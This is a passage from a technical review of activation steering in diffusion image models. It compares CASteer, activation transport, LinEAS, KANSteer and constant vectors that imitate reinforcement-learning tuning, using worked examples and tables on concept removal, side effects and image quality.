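Subtracting the nudity vectors at a constant strength had similar effects on pictures made from the everyday COCO captions. In this test, FID compares the pictures with photographs.

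| Amount subtracted | CLIP score for the caption | FID against photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| Constant, strength 1 | 29.56 | 14.07 |
| Constant, strength 2 | 27.67 | 55.34 |
| CASteer's rule | 30.69 | 13.28 |

At strength 1, FID against photographs was almost the same as without steering, but the images matched their captions less well, which FID alone would not have shown. At strength 2, FID nearly quadrupled, so general quality had clearly collapsed.

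Gaintseva and colleagues also tried a version with clipping, which apparently subtracts the vector only from patches whose dot product with it is positive. With the Snoopy vectors at strength 2, clipping reduced FID for Mickey only slightly, from 141.1 to 139.5. Most of the patches that mattered seem to have had a positive dot product with the Snoopy vector even in pictures of Mickey, so the sign of the dot product is a poor test for whether Snoopy is present.

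These results are good evidence that constant subtraction can damage unrelated images, but weaker evidence that it cannot remove a concept. The researchers tried only two strengths, and they scaled every vector to length 1, which discarded the differences in size between layers.

Suppose the average difference is (6, 0) at one layer and (0.5, 0) at another. Scaling turns both into (1, 0), so a strength of 2 subtracts (2, 0) at each layer. At the first layer, this moves an activation of (6, 2) only to (4, 2), which keeps most of the concept. At the second, it moves (0.5, 2) to (−1.5, 2), far beyond the intended (0, 2). A constant strength could therefore be too weak at some layers and too strong at others, which would produce both the poor removal and the heavy damage.

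A fairer test of plain CAA would keep the natural lengths. Plain CAA might then remove Snoopy more effectively, but it would still shift every patch in every unrelated picture.

### Three kinds of side effect

Steering can change unrelated images in three ways. It can add the steered attribute where nobody wanted it, degrade similar concepts, or alter the quality or layout of images in general. Distinguishing these changes is useful because they require different tests.

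Steering may add an attribute to images where it doesn't belong, such as blur in a picture of a golden retriever. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested for this by computing the CLIP score between unrelated pictures and a text that names the attribute. Steering may also add attributes that are merely associated with the intended concept. CASteer's vectors for "hat" produced only girls and women when used in place of a prompt, so adding a hat with them might also change the wearer.

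Attributes can also end up on the wrong object in an image. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods that remove concepts by changing a model's weights or its text encoder. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. The paper reports increased leakage of this kind, ranging from 17.13 to 26.08 percent across the methods. None of the six is CAA, but the test would work just as well for steering.

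Removing Snoopy clearly damages pictures of similar concepts. The table gives the FID between steered and unsteered pictures of five other concepts in three models. All the results use CASteer's usual rule, in which the steering strength depends on the input, so they show the damage that remains even with this adjustment.

| Pictures of | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 93.0 | 69.0 | 94.3 |
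| SpongeBob | 81.4 | 58.4 | 68.0 |
| Pikachu | 38.3 | 27.8 | 45.2 |
| Dogs | 31.8 | 37.9 | 48.6 |
| Legislators | 40.9 | 27.4 | 25.0 |

Mickey changed most in all three models, followed by SpongeBob. Snoopy is a dog, but pictures of dogs changed much less than pictures of either character. The effect apparently depends on how similarly the model represents two concepts, and these models seem to represent Snoopy as closer to Mickey than to a real dog. Researchers therefore can't rely on dictionary definitions or a hierarchy of categories to choose which neighbouring concepts to test. Replacing a concept can also affect its neighbours. According to *MidSteer* (2026), when CASteer turned horses into motorcycles, it also altered pictures of cows and dogs.

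Plain CAA could harm similar concepts more than others, even though it shifts all activations equally, because the same shift can affect some pictures more. If the Snoopy vector includes a general "cartoon character" direction, subtracting it removes a feature that is necessary for a picture of Mickey but absent from a picture of a legislator. A larger J(h)v for Mickey would also make the harm to Mickey greater.

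The choice of test pictures can reverse a conclusion about which method protects other concepts best. In tests by Gaintseva and colleagues, a trained eraser called SPM changed the five other concepts least, with an FID of 22.1 for Mickey and 5.5 for legislators in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Saha and colleagues tested SPM on the same model with a much larger set of 5,056 prompts, which combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". After erasing each concept, they checked whether the model could still produce the others.

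Before erasure, a CLIP-based classifier found the requested concept in 92 percent of the pictures that should have stayed intact. After erasure, it found the concept in 53 to 67 percent, depending on the method, with SPM lowest. SPM also came last according to three other recognition models. Accuracy was lower for concepts closer to the erased one. A likely reason these results contradict the Snoopy experiments is that many of the prompts differ from the erased concept by only a word or two, whereas even Mickey is fairly far from Snoopy. Neither paper includes a comparable test of plain CAA, so the five concepts in the Snoopy experiments may also make steering look better than it is.

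Global changes affect pictures regardless of their subject, as in the collapse in quality at a constant strength of 2. In the FLUX.1 experiments with sparse-autoencoder vectors, steering at all seven denoising steps caused visible artefacts, so *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* shows examples steered at only the first five. FID against photographs is suitable for detecting such damage if one also checks how well the pictures match their prompts.

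Changes of layout are harder to detect with FID, because a rearranged picture can be just as good as the original. Gaintseva and colleagues used LPIPS to measure the change when they removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pictures in Van Gogh's style changed by 0.46 on average, and pictures in the styles of four other artists, which should have stayed the same, changed by 0.31. But GPT-4o recognised the other artists' styles in 88 percent of the pictures, compared with 95 percent before the removal. Much of the change therefore seems to have been in content or layout rather than style.

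Whether such a change counts as damage depends on the use. Someone who asks for a Rembrandt-style portrait and never sees the unsteered version loses little if the sitter faces the other way. An illustrator removing one detail from a finished composition would need a low LPIPS for every picture, not just a low average.

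## What can one fixed, averaged vector do, and what does it miss?

Plain CAA cannot choose which images to change, but some goals apply to every image, such as making pictures look better or making the lettering on signs legible. Meral, Oktay and colleagues show in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that fixed vectors can achieve most of what expensive training does for such goals. Averaged vectors achieve much less, for reasons that also apply to CAA.

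### Constant vectors that imitate reinforcement learning

Developers often improve a finished image model with reinforcement learning. The model generates pictures, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The PickScore and HPSv2.1 rewards predict which pictures people would prefer. The OCR reward uses text-recognition software to check whether the picture contains the words requested in the prompt. GenEval checks whether the picture contains the right objects, with the right colours and positions.

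These improvements seem to need a different change for every prompt, since one sign should read "Deep Learning" and another "Tacos Save Lives". Meral and colleagues tested this using publicly available models that other groups had tuned in this way. They froze the weights of the original, untuned models and added steering vectors to the outputs of the blocks. The vectors differ between blocks, between the text and image streams, between the two guidance runs, and between the early and late denoising steps, but they are the same for every prompt, token and seed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium needs 188 vectors with 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the reinforcement-learning update they approximate.

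The researchers made the vectors in two ways. The first averages differences, as CAA does, but between two models instead of two prompts. They ran the tuned and the original model on the same noisy images, subtracted the block outputs and averaged the differences over tokens, prompts and steps. They worked through the blocks in order, with the earlier vectors already in place, so that no block's vector repeated a change an earlier one had made, whereas SHIFT does nothing to prevent such repetition.

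The second way is to fit the vectors to the tuned model's output by minimising

loss = average of ‖v_steered(x, t, y) − v_tuned(x, t, y)‖²

Here x is a noisy image, t is its noise level and y is the prompt. These models predict the velocity v instead of the noise, and v gives the direction in which the sampler moves the noisy image. To obtain x, the researchers generated a finished picture with the tuned model and mixed noise into it. They then adjusted only the steering vectors by gradient descent. The loss does not include the reward, so the vectors can raise the reward only by imitating the tuned model. Sampling and fitting took at most 17 hours per image model on one H100 GPU.

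The table shows how much of the tuned model's reward gain each set of vectors recovered on test prompts.

| Original model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, no penalty | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | OCR | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
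| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The "no penalty" version was trained without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. On two video models, the fitted vectors recovered 111.9 and 89.8 percent of the gain, while the averaged vectors recovered about 60 percent.

An average score could hide many failures, so the researchers also counted successes in individual pictures. The original model rendered the requested text exactly in 21.4 percent of cases, the tuned model in 62.9 percent, and the original with fitted vectors in 60.2 percent. The direction of the vectors matters, since random vectors of the same lengths lowered PickScore by 4.7 points, while the fitted ones raised it by 1.4.

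Meral and colleagues then trained the vectors directly with reinforcement learning, starting from zero. These vectors achieved 103.6 percent of the tuned models' gain on PickScore and 104.6 percent on OCR. Constant vectors can therefore reach the full gain on these two rewards, and the fitted vectors miss a few percent because of how they were fitted. In a study, 25 raters preferred the steered pictures to the tuned models' pictures 50 to 52 percent of the time.

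A constant vector seems able to bring out abilities that the model already has, but it is less good at adding a face that is new to the model. The researchers used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few example pictures, to teach FLUX.1-dev six fictional people, then fitted constant vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial likeness, compared with 81 to 91 percent for a LoRA with the same number of parameters. In the published examples, the vectors reproduce a person's general look but give them a different face. With the reinforcement-learning targets, by contrast, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage on any of the image models tested.

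### Why averaging misses part of the gain

The averaged vectors fall short in different ways for PickScore and OCR. Meral and colleagues rescaled both the averaged and the fitted vectors, and split the fitted vectors into a part along the average and a part perpendicular to it. The table shows the gain in raw reward in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| What they added | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|
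| Averaged vectors | 0.952 | 0.074 |
| Averaged vectors at the fitted lengths | 1.231 | 0.201 |
| Fitted vectors at the averaged lengths | 1.123 | 0.157 |
| Fitted vectors, part along the average | 0.920 | 0.078 |
| Fitted vectors, perpendicular part | 0.542 | 0.312 |
| Fitted vectors | 1.416 | 0.325 |

For PickScore, the researchers conclude that the averaged vector points in nearly the right direction but is too short. Lengthening it raised the gain from 0.952 to 1.231, or 87 percent of what the fitted vectors achieved. For OCR, the part perpendicular to the average kept 96 percent of the gain on its own, so the gain lies mostly off the averaged direction.

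The table also complicates this account. For both rewards, the component of the fitted vectors along the average raised the reward about as much as the average itself did. The fit therefore seems to have kept the average roughly unchanged and added a perpendicular component. Lengthening the average substitutes fairly well for that component on PickScore and less well on OCR, where it still reaches 62 percent of the fitted vectors' gain.

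The perpendicular addition can be small. One OCR fit that started from the average still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it after training. In two coordinates, this is like an average of (3, 0) and a fitted vector of (3, 0.75). Someone comparing only their directions would conclude that the two vectors were practically the same, but text rendering depends mainly on the second coordinate, where they differ.

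An average also gives each activation change the same weight, whatever its effect on the picture. Suppose the later layers multiply a coordinate by 1 for one prompt and by 3 for another. The tuned model leaves the coordinate alone for the first prompt and raises it by 2 for the second, so the output should change by 0 and 6. The averaged shift of 1 changes the output by 1 and 3 instead, for a total squared error of 1² + 3² = 10. The constant shift with the smallest error is 1.8, which changes the output by 1.8 and 5.4 and reduces the error to 3.6.

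The longer shift is a better compromise because it comes closer to the tuned model where the output is most sensitive. But it also makes a larger unwanted change for the first prompt, where the tuned model made none. Fitting finds the best constant shift for the training prompts as a whole, so if most of them need the change, the rest get it too.

A further measurement suggests that the average does so much worse on OCR because more of what OCR training changes varies between inputs and cancels out in an average. The researchers averaged the change that each tuned model's LoRA makes at each block and added only this average to the original model. This closed 62.5 percent of the squared difference in velocity between the original and the PickScore-tuned model, but only 30.8 percent for the OCR-tuned one. The fitted vectors closed 88.4 percent for PickScore and 68.9 percent for OCR. They still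 recovered 94.4 percent of the OCR gain, so much of the remaining difference seems to have little to do with legible text.

Different vectors can also work about equally well. Two OCR fits, one started from zero and the other from the average, gained 0.317 and 0.324 on the same prompts, although their cosine similarity was only 0.33. The vector researchers find for a concept is therefore not necessarily the model's only direction for it.

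These results come from comparing a tuned model with an untuned one, so they do not show how far CAA vectors made from contrast pairs fall short of the best possible fixed vector. But the averaging is the same. When a CAA vector has little effect, a better fixed vector may exist, and raising the strength will reach it only if the average already points in the right direction.

### How one vector changes each picture differently

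The vectors contain no information about the prompt, so anything specific to the prompt must come from the frozen model. A formula shows how this can happen in joint attention, where image patches and text tokens share one sequence.

Let m be the share of its attention that an image patch gives to the text tokens, with the rest going to other patches. Suppose steering adds the same vector δ_key to the key of every text token and the same vector δ_val to every text value. The share then changes from m to m′:

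m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q · δ_key / √d)

where q is the patch's query and d is the number of entries in a key. The output of the attention head for that patch changes by

change = (m′ − m)(text average − image average) + m′ δ_val

The text average is the weighted mean of the values the patch reads from the text, and the image average is the weighted mean of the values it reads from the other patches.

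Suppose two patches each give 20 percent of their attention to the text, so m/(1 − m) is 0.25. If the exponential is 4 for the first patch, the ratio becomes 1 and its text share rises to 50 percent. If the second patch's query is perpendicular to δ_key, its exponential is 1 and its text share stays at 20 percent. If the text average is (4, 0), the image average is (0, 0) and δ_val is (0, 1), the first patch changes by 0.3 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 0.5), and the second changes by (0, 0.2).

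With another prompt, the text average might be (−4, 0). The same steering would then change the first patch by (−1.2, 0.5), almost the opposite direction from before. So a shared key shift can make certain patches read more from the text, whatever the text contains, which would help with lettering on any sign. A shared value shift adds the same vector to every patch, scaled by how much that patch reads from the text.

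Cross-attention works differently because image patches attend only to text tokens. The key shift multiplies the weight of every text token by the same factor, exp(q · δ_key / √d). Softmax divides by the sum of the weights, which is scaled by the same factor, so the shift cancels. A shared value shift adds δ_val to the output for every patch. Adding a fixed vector to the cross-attention outputs, where CASteer intervenes, also changes all patches equally at first, and only later layers can make the effect differ between them.

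In a test on Wan2.1, a video model with cross-attention, adding a constant only to the input used to compute the keys recovered 1 percent of the reward gain. Adding a constant to the whole text input, which also affects the values, recovered 95 percent. Constant vectors can therefore work with cross-attention, but they have to act through the values.

The formula is exact only if the shifts are the same for all text tokens during attention. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, normalisation layers come between the steering vector and the keys and values, and generally make the shifts differ between tokens. To test whether steering works through the text tokens' keys and values in the real model, Meral and colleagues let the image patches of a steered model read the keys and values those tokens would have had without steering, while everything else stayed steered. Only 20.5 percent of the OCR gain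 and 10.5 percent of the PickScore gain remained. For a prompt about a stone tablet inscribed "Kingdom of the Sun", the clean lettering became garbled again.

The tuned models depend on the same route. They kept 26.4 percent of their OCR gain and 24.5 percent of their PickScore gain under the same replacement. When the reset was instead applied to what text tokens read from the image, at least 84.4 percent of the gain remained in all four cases.

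Another swap shows that the vectors reproduce the content of the tuned model's change as well as its route. When the patches of the OCR-tuned model used keys and values from the steered original model, the gain was 95.2 percent of its normal size with the OCR vectors and 44.0 percent with the PickScore vectors. Together, these interventions are strong evidence for the mechanism in this one model.

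Adding only part of the fitted set shows where most of the effect comes from.

| Vectors added | PickScore gain | OCR gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.416 | 0.325 |
| Text stream only | 1.310 | 0.254 |
| Image stream only | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| Early steps only | 1.155 | 0.309 |
| Late steps only | 0.244 | 0.044 |
| Prompted run only | 1.500 | 0.344 |
| Empty-prompt run only | −1.335 | −0.046 |

The early steps were also important in the SHIFT experiments on FLUX.1-schnell. The last two rows fit the way classifier-free guidance combines the two runs. At the strength of 4.5 used here, it multiplies a change in the prompted run by 4.5 and a change in the empty run by −3.5. Leaving out the vectors for the empty run improved both rewards, probably because it made the net change larger.

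Steering the image stream can also work. New vectors fitted for that stream alone recovered 84.9 percent of the PickScore gain and 91.4 percent of the OCR gain. The vectors in a full set each contribute part of the gain, so the small gain from its image-stream vectors does not mean that steering the image stream is ineffective.

### The side effects come with the gain

Tuning for PickScore makes colours more muted and images more alike, and the fitted vectors reproduce both effects almost exactly. The table gives values relative to the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so 1 means no change.

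| Measure | Tuned model | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Colour energy | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| Diversity within a prompt | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Diversity for an empty prompt | 0.850 | 0.847 |

Colour energy measures how much the colours vary within a picture, excluding brightness. Diversity is the average difference between the embeddings of pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds. The steered model has lost nearly half of both. Without the penalty for drifting, colour energy fell further, to 0.379 for the tuned model and 0.377 for the corresponding vectors.

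The muted colours account for little of the gain in reward. Meral and colleagues fitted a simple colour adjustment that gave the original model's pictures the tuned model's colours, and it recovered only 8 percent of the PickScore gain. The loss of colour comes from the fitting method, which imitates everything the tuned model does, including unwanted changes. A confound in a set of contrast pairs gets into a CAA vector in the same way.

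An ordinary test of steering could easily miss the loss of diversity, because each steered picture might still be attractive and match its prompt. Noticing that different seeds now give similar pictures requires comparing several seeds for the same prompt.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

Even a well-chosen constant can change only the average of the activations, not their spread. Activation transport, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, adjusts both. It treats each number in an activation separately and replaces its value a with

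T(a) = ωa + β

The method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For single numbers and the squared cost used here, the cheapest plan is to sort both sets and match the smallest source value with the smallest target value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. Activation transport chooses ω and β to fit these matched values as closely as possible:

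ω = Σ ãᵢ b̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ²

β = m_b − ω m_a

Here m_a and m_b are the averages of the source and target values, and ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ are the sorted values after subtracting those averages.

Suppose a number a takes the values 0, 4 and 8 for ordinary pictures and 5, 6 and 7 for anime pictures. The averages are 4 and 6, so a mean shift adds 2 and gives 2, 6 and 10. The average is now right, but 2 and 10 fall outside the anime range of 5 to 7. Activation transport uses the map ωa + β, with ω = (4 + 0 + 4)/(16 + 0 + 16) = 0.25 and β = 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 5, which turns the three values into 5, 6 and 7.

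If the target values differ from the source values only by a constant c, subtracting each set's average makes the two sets identical. Then ω is 1, β is c, and the map is just the mean shift a + c. For two normal distributions, ω is the ratio of their standard deviations, so a mean shift is correct exactly when the spreads are equal. Rodríguez and colleagues show that in Gemma 2 the spreads for toxic and non-toxic text often differ.

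The strength λ runs from 0 to 1 and blends the old value with the new one:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β)

The paper argues that this makes strength easier to interpret than in CAA, since 1 means a complete move to the target. But when ω = 1, the formula reduces to the CAA formula, a + λβ, so a strength of 1 already has this meaning in CAA if the vector has not been rescaled.

For images, they estimated the maps from 2,048 everyday captions, each with and without words describing a style, such as anime, art nouveau or watercolour. They then applied the maps to FLUX.1-schnell and a four-step version of SDXL. At full strength in SDXL, a CLIP-based classifier recognised the style in about 95 percent of pictures, up from about 12 percent. The pictures kept about 80 percent of their similarity to the original caption, though any change of style would probably reduce that similarity somewhat.

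In the published SDXL examples, the mean shift failed to apply an art nouveau style to a picture of a plane, and failed to apply either art nouveau or impressionism to a picture of a fire engine. The full map worked in all three cases. In FLUX, however, the full map had only a weak effect for some styles, including watercolour. Image models also often draw an object that the prompt says is absent, such as the elephant in "a pink elephant is missing". In the SDXL examples, both the full map and the mean shift removed the elephant.

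In the language model Gemma 2, the full map reduced toxic replies from 4.17 to 0.56 percent, and the mean shift reduced them to 0.54 percent, so matching the spread as well did not help. It helped slightly with truthfulness, where accuracy was 26.0 percent with the full map and 25.1 percent with the mean shift. For making the model write about a concept such as football, the full map worked best at a strength of about 1 and the mean shift at about 2.5, so the averaged vector was too short, as it was with PickScore.

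Matching the spread is thus a modest improvement. Because each number gets its own map, every number can end up in its proper range while the combination is one the model never produces. The method also applies the same maps whether or not a picture involves the concept. In the example above, a value of 0 would move to 5 in a picture of a dog, just as it would in a portrait.

### Training all the layers together

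Activation transport computes its maps one layer at a time. LinEAS, from Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, uses the same kind of map but trains all the layers together. To compute its loss, LinEAS runs the source prompts through the steered model and the target prompts through the original one. At every layer, it sorts the two sets of values for each activation, as above, and adds up the squared differences. Training therefore accounts for how a change in an early layer affects all later layers. An optional penalty sets most of the maps to make no change, so steering affects fewer activations.

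The LinEAS paper tests its method on DMD2, the one-step model from the blurring experiment, with five styles and 32 example prompts on each side. The cosine similarity between the pictures and the name of the style was 0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for activation transport, and both methods preserved the original picture about equally well. The difference was much larger when ten participants chose which picture best combined the prompt with the style while staying faithful to the original. They chose LinEAS 63.3 percent of the time, activation transport 24.4 percent, and a version of inference-time intervention 12.4 percent.

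The same paper reports a failure of CAA in language models. With vectors in every layer of Gemma 2, CAA lowered toxicity from 4.00 to 0.80 percent, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 53.0 to 26.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. With a vector in the middle layer only, accuracy stayed at 51.5 percent but toxicity did not fall. LinEAS lowered toxicity to 0.73 percent with an accuracy of 52.2 percent.

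This probably comes more from how the vectors add up than from mean shifts themselves. Suppose each of three layers adds 1 to the concept in the residual stream. The differences measured after each layer are then 1, 2 and 3, and adding all of them gives 6 instead of the intended 3. The mean shift in the activation transport experiments avoided this overcounting by changing what each layer adds to the stream, and it lowered toxicity in the same model while reducing MMLU by only 1.5 points. The LinEAS comparison also used CAA at a fixed strength of 1, and a lower strength might have done less damage.

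### Concepts that follow a curve

All these methods move activations along straight lines. For a concept with stages in between, such as hair that can be straight, wavy or coily, the line between the two ends may miss the middle. Suppose straight hair is at (0, 0), wavy hair at (1, 2) and coily hair at (4, 0). The difference between the ends is (4, 0). Adding a quarter of it to straight hair gives (1, 0), and no strength gives wavy hair's (1, 2).

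Butt and colleagues measured how far real concepts depart from a straight line in FLUX.1-schnell. They wrote prompts for five ordered stages of each concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They recorded what one influential block adds to the image stream and calculated how much of the move from the first stage to each later one lies off the line between the first and last stages. A score of 0 means the stage is on that line, and 1 means the move is perpendicular to it. Every intermediate stage scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

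They conclude that at most 30 percent of the move to a typical intermediate stage lies along the line. If the scale compares lengths, as its description suggests, that figure is too low. The parts along the line and perpendicular to it combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so a score of 0.7 leaves √(1 − 0.7²), or about 71 percent of the length, along the line. The departures are still large, but some may depend on the choice of stages. Time of day, one of the listed concepts, runs from the blue hour through midday to night. A path that starts and ends in the dark but passes through daylight could hardly be straight.

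Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve. An encoder e converts an activation x into a single number that says how far along the concept it is. A decoder γ converts such a number back into a point on the curve. To steer by α, the method finds the current position, moves α further along and adds the difference between the two points:

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

In the hair example, let positions 0, 1 and 2 on the curve be (0, 0), (1, 2) and (4, 0). Moving one unit from straight hair adds (1, 2), and moving one unit from wavy hair adds (3, −2). A straight path from the first point to the last would add (2, 0) both times. If the curve is a line, γ(z) = c + zw, the difference between the two points is always αw, and the method becomes ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

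To train the encoder and decoder, the researchers generated all five stages from the same seed. For every pair of stages i and j, with i before j, the curve should reproduce the observed change:

loss = Σ ‖γ(e(xⱼ)) − γ(e(xᵢ)) − (xⱼ − xᵢ)‖² + penalty

The penalty applies when the encoder puts the stages in the wrong order. The encoder and decoder are both Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are built from learned functions of one variable. The decoder has a separate function for each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation, so one can plot how each number changes along the concept.

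The results below are averages over the concepts tested, for FLUX.1-schnell with one denoising step.

| Measure | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Directional CLIP (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| FID (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.243 | 0.228 |
| Unexplained change in activations | 0.619 | 0.467 |

Directional CLIP is the cosine similarity between the change in the picture's embedding and the change in the text's embedding, for example from "straight hair" to "wavy hair". FID compares the steered pictures with pictures generated from prompts for each stage, so here it measures whether steering produces realistic versions of the stages.

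In the published examples, steering along a straight line leaves the hair straight as the strength increases and then abruptly makes it curly, while steering along the curve passes through wavy hair. The same curves, trained on one-step activations, also outperformed the line in FLUX.1-dev, with a directional CLIP score of 0.110 versus 0.053. Curves trained on only the first three stages extended to the last two better than a line did, although FID rose to 61.7.

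The curve does not beat the line on every measure for every concept. In the final stage of the butterfly concept, which starts with a caterpillar, the line changed the picture less, with an LPIPS of 0.068 against 0.229 for the curve. But this was mainly because the line hardly produced a butterfly, as its directional CLIP was only 0.012, against 0.108 for the curve.

The curvature itself is a less certain explanation for the improvement. By the researchers' own measure, only 25 percent of the variation along the learned hair curve is non-linear, and only 14 percent along the curve for facial expression. KANSteer also differs from the straight-line method in that its change to each patch depends on where that patch already is along the concept. The comparison doesn't include a straight path with an amount that varies from patch to patch, which would separate the two explanations. Even the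 curve leaves 47 percent of the change in activations unexplained.

The test pictures also used new seeds but the same prompt templates as the training pictures. Every picture in the hair test was of a young woman with long hair, so the experiment doesn't show how the hair curve would affect a picture of a boat. The encoder assigns a position on the curve to any activation, including one from a patch with no hair, and the method then moves that activation too.

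## Can the shift be matched to how much of the concept is present?

CASteer matches the amount it subtracts from each patch to how much of the concept that patch contains. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that the right amount depends on both the prompt and the patch. "A furious man" expresses more anger than "an angry man", and in either picture the anger is in the face, not the wall behind it.

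### Subtracting in proportion

Let c be the cross-attention output at one patch and s the steering vector for that layer and denoising step, scaled to length 1. The rule is

c′ = c − β⟨s, c⟩s

where ⟨s, c⟩ is the dot product and β is the steering strength. Because s has length 1, the dot product is the length of the part of c that lies along s.

Suppose s = (1, 0), so the first coordinate measures the concept. A patch at (3, 2) scores 3, and at β = 1 it moves to (0, 2). A patch at (0, 2) scores 0 and stays there, whereas subtracting a constant (3, 0) would move it to (−3, 2).

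Gaintseva and colleagues support the rule with heat maps of the dot product with the Snoopy vector, taken from one layer of SDXL at the first denoising step. The maps are for three images, generated from prompts for a bright photo of Snoopy, of Pikachu and of a dog. The dot product is high at the patches that become Snoopy in the first image, and low everywhere in the other two. But the maps cover only three images and one of 70 layers, and they leave out Mickey Mouse, the character that removing Snoopy damages most.

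The rule can only remove or weaken a concept. A picture without a hat scores about 0 for "hat", so a shift proportional to that score adds almost nothing. To add a concept, CASteer goes back to a constant shift, c + αs, at every patch, and the best α differs between concepts. In their conference abstract, Gaintseva and colleagues say that both removal and addition work "without altering unaffected regions", but the formula for addition has no term that could leave a region unchanged.

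### Reflection and clipping

At β = 2, the rule reflects (3, 2) to (−3, 2). The part along s changes sign and the part perpendicular to s stays the same, so the activation keeps its length. Gaintseva and colleagues give this as their reason for using β = 2 in their main experiments. At β = 1, the rule would remove the part along s and still leave the perpendicular part unchanged, so the activation's length would shrink from 3.6 to 2.

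Reflection also works in the other direction. A patch at (−1, 2) has a negative score, and at β = 2 it moves to (1, 2), so a rule meant to remove the concept has added some. Clipping prevents this by treating negative scores as zero:

c′ = c − β max(⟨s, c⟩, 0)s

With clipping, (−1, 2) stays put and (3, 2) still moves to (−3, 2).

The problem gets worse at higher strengths. At β = 4, the unclipped rule moves (−1, 2) to (3, 2), which has as much of the concept as the patch we wanted to change. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect that this happens in practice. They removed nudity from pictures made with I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that mostly lead image models to produce inappropriate content, and counted exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector.

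| Strength β | SANA, unclipped | SANA, clipped | SDXL, unclipped | SDXL, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 91 | 91 | 282 | 282 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 86 | 89 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 26 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 21 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Without clipping, the count in SANA falls until β = 2 and then rises again, whereas with clipping the count stays at 2. The pattern in SDXL is similar but weaker. These counts are small, and clipping may not fully prevent the rise. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a clipped variant of the rule in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the count fell from 13 at β = 2 to 4 at β = 3 but rose to 16 at β = 4.

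At β = 1, the rule removes the whole component along s, yet almost a third of the detections in SDXL remain. Part of the concept must therefore lie outside the averaged direction or affect the image by another route. Pushing the component past zero seems to compensate for this.

How strongly one can steer depends on the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID against photographs stays between 13 and 14 up to β = 2, then rises to 21.1 at β = 2.5 and 51.1 at β = 4. Clipping reduces the last two figures to 16.1 and 36.5. In SDXL and SANA, FID hardly changes up to β = 4.

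### Folding the rule into the weights

Without clipping, the rule is multiplication by a fixed matrix:

c′ = (I − βssᵀ)c

Here I is the identity matrix, and ssᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the part of c along s. With s = (1, 0) and β = 2, the whole operation changes the sign of the first coordinate. In SDXL and SANA, the last operation in a cross-attention layer is itself multiplication by a weight matrix W, so one can combine the two in advance:

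W_new = (I − βssᵀ)W

The new matrix is the same size as W, so it can replace W in the saved model, which then generates steered pictures with no extra computation. Steering several concepts requires multiplying by several such matrices.

The clipped rule can't be written as multiplication by a matrix. Multiplying opposite vectors by a matrix always gives opposite results, so a matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) must also send (−1, 0) to (0, 0). The clipped rule at β = 1 sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) but leaves (−1, 0) unchanged.

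Folding also requires one vector per layer for the whole run, because the weights don't change between denoising steps. The SDXL and SANA experiments meet this condition when they use vectors taken from one-step models. The main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't, because they use a separate vector for each step. The first step's vectors could be reused throughout and folded in, but without clipping this version leaves 27 nudity detections, compared with 12 for the full set of per-step vectors. Folded weights would also apply to both guidance runs.

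### How much it removes

CASteer removes nudity very effectively. All results in this table use β = 2. The right half shows the share of I2P pictures that a second classifier, Q16, classified as inappropriate after steering with the average of seven vectors, one each for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity.

| Model | Body parts, unsteered | Unclipped | Clipped | Inappropriate, unsteered | Unclipped | Clipped |
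|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 12 | 7 | 48.9% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| SDXL | 282 | 27 | 26 | 42.0% | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| SANA | 91 | 9 | 2 | 46.1% | 40.1% | 30.5% |

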